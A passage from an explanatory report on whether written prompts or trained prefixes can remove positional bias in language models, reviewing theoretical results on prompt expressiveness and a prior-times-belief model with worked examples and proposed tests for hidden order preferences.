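Here c depends only on the prefix, g_i also depends on token i, and h_j also depends on token j. The h_j term can therefore raise one candidate's score relative to another's.

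The last term can also make attention more even. Suppose every token gives half its attention to the prefix, and h_j is the same for all three candidates. The differences between their scores then shrink to a quarter, because ½ × ½ = ¼. The ratio between the first candidate's weight and each of the others falls from 3 to the fourth root of 3, or about 1.32. If we exclude attention to the prefix, the weights change from 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 to about 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. Real models have other components that could weaken or reverse this effect, but the example shows that the ratios are no longer fixed after the first layer.

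In the 2023 abstract of their paper, Petrov, Torr and Bibi wrote that prefix methods are "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning and "cannot learn novel tasks" that need new attention patterns. In the ICLR version (2024), they changed these phrases to "potentially less expressive" and "may not be able to". They also acknowledge that they mostly tested toy problems and that their results may not apply to written prompts placed after the content, where many users put their instructions. Even the stronger wording would not have settled whether a prompt can remove positional bias, because a method can be less expressive than fine-tuning overall and still be able to remove one particular bias.

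Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the claim on full-sized models in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*. They trained prefixes for LLaMA2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-3B and examined attention in the last layer. They excluded attention to the prefix and rescaled the rest to isolate the ratios of attention between content tokens. The patterns still differed considerably from the original model's.

They also measured how closely the representations in the eighteenth layer of Qwen2.5-3B matched those of the original model, on a scale where 1 means identical. The similarity was 0.88 with a prefix of 16 vectors, 0.82 with 32 and 0.80 with 64, compared with 0.998 after LoRA fine-tuning.

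The attention comparison used only one example from each of two datasets, and the similarity scores measure attention indirectly. Still, the results are good evidence against applying the single-layer limit to a deep model, though they don't show that a prefix can spread attention evenly. The prefixes performed worse than LoRA, so the large changes they caused were not necessarily useful.

Wang, Chen and colleagues attribute this poor performance to competition for attention. A long prefix can draw attention away from the input, while a short one has little effect on a long input. If all tokens received equal attention, a 30-token instruction would get 38% of it next to a 50-token question, but only 0.6% next to a 5,000-token list. Real attention is uneven, so an instruction may get much more than these shares. Still, the calculation suggests one reason a single added sentence may do little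 when the list is long.

A written prompt is also far more restricted than a trained prefix, as Petrov and colleagues show by counting. With a vocabulary of V tokens, a one-token prompt has only V possible values, but there are V^V ways to assign an output token to every input token. With three tokens, a one-token prompt can select at most 3 of the 27 possible assignments, while a single trained vector can select any of them in a suitably built transformer. The success of soft prompts therefore doesn't guarantee that any sequence of ordinary words could do the same.

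### Theorems about written prompts

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that it is NP-complete to decide whether any written prompt up to a certain length can reduce a model's error on a task below a chosen level. No known method does this efficiently in every case, so a researcher who searches for a good prompt and fails has only weak evidence that none exists. However, the result describes the hardest cases, and good prompts may be easy to find for particular models and tasks.

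The researchers also prove that a prompt much shorter than the answer can strongly affect the beginning of the answer, but its effect on the average error per token becomes negligible. This has little bearing on a choice from a list, where the answer may be a single name or number. It could matter for a thinking model that writes thousands of tokens before choosing, because a fairness instruction might lose influence along the way. But the theorem concerns the average over the whole output and does not predict how the model will make its final choice.

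A very long prompt can instead make the model's answer depend too little on the question. If the prompt leads the model to a certain answer on one question, the model becomes almost as likely to give that answer to any other question of the same length that ends with the same token. On a multiple-choice test, this would mean choosing the same letter every time. But the proof requires the answer to be longer than the question, so it does not apply to a model that reads twenty product descriptions and names one.

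Prompts whose length is proportional to the answer can avoid both problems, although the proof covers only certain specially designed transformers.

Another of their theorems is more useful for testing debiasing prompts. A prompt may work well on the lists used to choose it and then fail on new ones. Suppose someone tests prompts of up to L tokens on N cases, and the vocabulary has T tokens. With probability 1 − δ, every prompt's success rate in the test will be within ε of its true rate if

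N ≥ (√(8L ln(T + 1)) + √(½ ln(1/δ)))² / ε²

N is about 260,000 for 30-token prompts, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a margin of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence. It is this large because the guarantee covers every possible prompt of that length. Comparing six sentences takes far fewer cases, but an automated search through many thousands of wordings could easily find one that does well on the test lists by luck.

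### Prompts as evidence about the task

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses probability theory to describe an ideal model that has learned many tasks in training and treats the prompt as evidence about which one it faces. A long enough written prompt can make this model perform as well as possible on any single task that the training covered. A prompt may not be enough if the target is a mixture of tasks or requires behaviour unlike anything in training.

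The researchers tested these predictions with coin flips. They trained small networks on coins of every possible bias, from always tails to always heads. After h heads in n flips, an ideal model estimates the chance of heads as

(h + 1) / (n + 2)

Suppose a user wants the model to predict a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. A prompt of three tails gives the right estimate, 1/5, but a single head afterwards raises it to 2/6, or 33%. A prompt with 199 heads in 998 flips also gives 20%, but one more head barely changes the estimate.

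No prompt of this kind works if the coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 20% or 80% of the time, because evidence strong enough to identify one coin also rules out the other. Trained soft prompts could not fully solve this problem either, but fine-tuning could.

Under the theory, whether a prompt can remove positional bias depends partly on whether the model has already learned to judge candidates without regard to order. Models have probably read many lists whose order meant nothing, so a statement that the order is random might be useful evidence. Genewein and colleagues did not test this. Their ideal model would favour early items only if its training data justified it, but the causal mask can produce this preference even with balanced data. The theory may therefore overstate what a prompt can do in a real transformer.

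### Proofs that soft prompts can do almost anything

*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves that soft prompts can determine which function a transformer with fixed weights approximates. For any desired accuracy, the paper constructs one transformer that can approximate every function whose output never changes too abruptly as the input changes. A different soft prompt selects each function. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) contains a related proof for another specially designed transformer.

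These results refute the general claim that fixed weights mean fixed behaviour, but ordinary training may never produce such transformers. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, there are small sets of examples that no prompt of any length can make a single-layer transformer reproduce.

Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, proved that a network with one attention layer and random weights, rather than specially designed ones, can approximate a similarly broad class of functions. Each vector in the soft prompt acts as a stored example, and the network responds to a new input with an average of the stored outputs, weighted toward the nearest examples.

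This method can require enormously long prompts. Let n be the number of vectors in the prompt and d the number of dimensions in which the inputs vary. For the smoothest functions in the proof, the error is roughly proportional to

n^(−2/(2 + d))

Halving the error takes about 2.8 times as many vectors with one dimension and 2⁵¹ times as many, or about two million billion, with 100 dimensions. The network also receives one vector as its input, not an ordered list of candidates.

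The work on attention by Petrov and colleagues and by Wang, Chen and colleagues is the most relevant to positional bias, because it concerns how a prefix affects the attention given to one item relative to another in the same input. The theorems about all functions or all tasks are too general to apply here, because treating twenty positions evenly is only one behaviour, and a prompt might produce it even in a model that prompts cannot steer in many other ways. None of these proofs shows whether ordinary words can remove the bias from a particular trained model.

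### How reasoning can outweigh a preference

In the tests by Li and colleagues, thinking models showed almost no positional bias. As explained earlier, higher accuracy can hide a preference that is still there. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues describe a model's choice in a multiple-choice test as the product of two factors:

probability of choosing the option in place i ∝ prior for place i × belief in that option

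The prior is the model's preference for a position and its letter, regardless of which option is there. The belief is the model's estimate of how likely the option's content is to be correct. Multiplying the two for each option and scaling the products to add up to 1 gives the probabilities.

Take an invented example with two options and a prior of 0.7 for the first place and 0.3 for the second. If the model has a 60% belief in the right option and that option comes first, the model chooses it with probability

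(0.7 × 0.6) / (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.42 / 0.54 = 78%

If the right option comes second, the probability is

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.18 / 0.46 = 39%

The table compares this with a model that has the same prior but has become more certain of the answer.

| Belief in the right option | Accuracy when it is first | Accuracy when it is second | Position gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 78% | 39% | 39 points |
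| 95% | 98% | 89% | 9 points |

The gap shrinks by more than three quarters. If the model always picks the more probable option, the gap disappears once the model's belief in the right option exceeds 70%.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues found some support for this account. They estimated each model's prior from a small sample of questions and divided it out of the remaining answers. Most of the answers that changed were ones the model had given with little confidence, as the formula predicts.

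But the formula assumes that the prior is the same for every order of the options and that order does not affect the model's belief in their content. The causal mask makes both assumptions doubtful. The *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) uses an equivalent formula, in which the model's scores are the sum of a content term and a position term, and describes it as an approximation. In the decision models that Liu and colleagues tested, dividing out an average position preference made the results less consistent.

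Reasoning may also change the prior itself. In the economic choices described earlier, which had no correct answer, chain-of-thought prompting strengthened three small models' position preferences.

### Testing whether the preference is still there

A researcher can look for a hidden preference by giving the model a choice between equally good candidates. If the model has a 50% belief in each, then under the formula it will choose the first position 70% of the time, which is the prior itself. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* applies a similar principle, that two labels for the same option should receive equal probability. Following this principle was one of the weakest points of the models it tested. The study also found that such inconsistencies affect a model's choices only when it is nearly indifferent between the options, as we would expect of a preference that is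 otherwise outweighed.

A test for positional bias should use different candidates of equal quality and require the model to choose one, because ties can hide the bias. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports that judge models shown two identical answers in both orders called every pair a tie. But order did affect the verdicts when only one answer contained what looked like citations. In 100 independent choices between equally good candidates, a model with no positional preference would usually pick the first candidate between 40 and 60 times, while a model with a prior of 0.7 for the first position would pick it about 70 times.

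Another test works even when one candidate is somewhat better. The odds of choosing the first place are the probability of choosing it divided by the probability of not choosing it. The researcher measures these odds in both orders and multiplies the two results. Swapping the candidates turns the belief odds upside down, so they cancel, and only the square of the prior odds remains:

odds in one order × odds in the other = (prior odds)²

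In the example, this product is (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4, whether the model's belief in the right option is 60% or 95%. If reasoning only outweighed the preference, the accuracy gap would narrow but the product would stay at 5.4. If reasoning removed the preference, the product would fall to 1.

With a thinking model, the researcher may have to run the full reasoning many times with the candidates in each order to estimate the odds. The candidates also need to be fairly close in quality, because the odds are hard to measure when the model almost always makes the same choice.

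*BayesJudge* estimates a model's position preference separately from the quality of the answers. Using pairs of answers shown in both orders, it estimated a position parameter of −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, where zero means no preference and negative values indicate a preference for the second answer. Repeating the estimate with thinking switched on and off would help to show whether reasoning changes the preference.

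There is some evidence that a prompt can override the model's weights. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed the same piece of evidence at four positions among neutral text and asked for a probability each time. Without written reasoning, Qwen3's belief was 0.69 decibels higher when the evidence came first than when it came later. Decibels are a logarithmic scale, and on the usual definition this difference raises the odds by about 17%. Further training reduced the effect to 0.18 decibels. Written reasoning lowered it again, and in one pair of models it produced a slight preference for later positions. Because the test measures the stated probability, a correct final answer cannot hide the effect of order.

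But reasoning does not always remove the influence of position. Ebadian and colleagues found that even when a model judged a pair of experiment designs correctly in both orders, the order still affected the length of its reasoning and its stated confidence.
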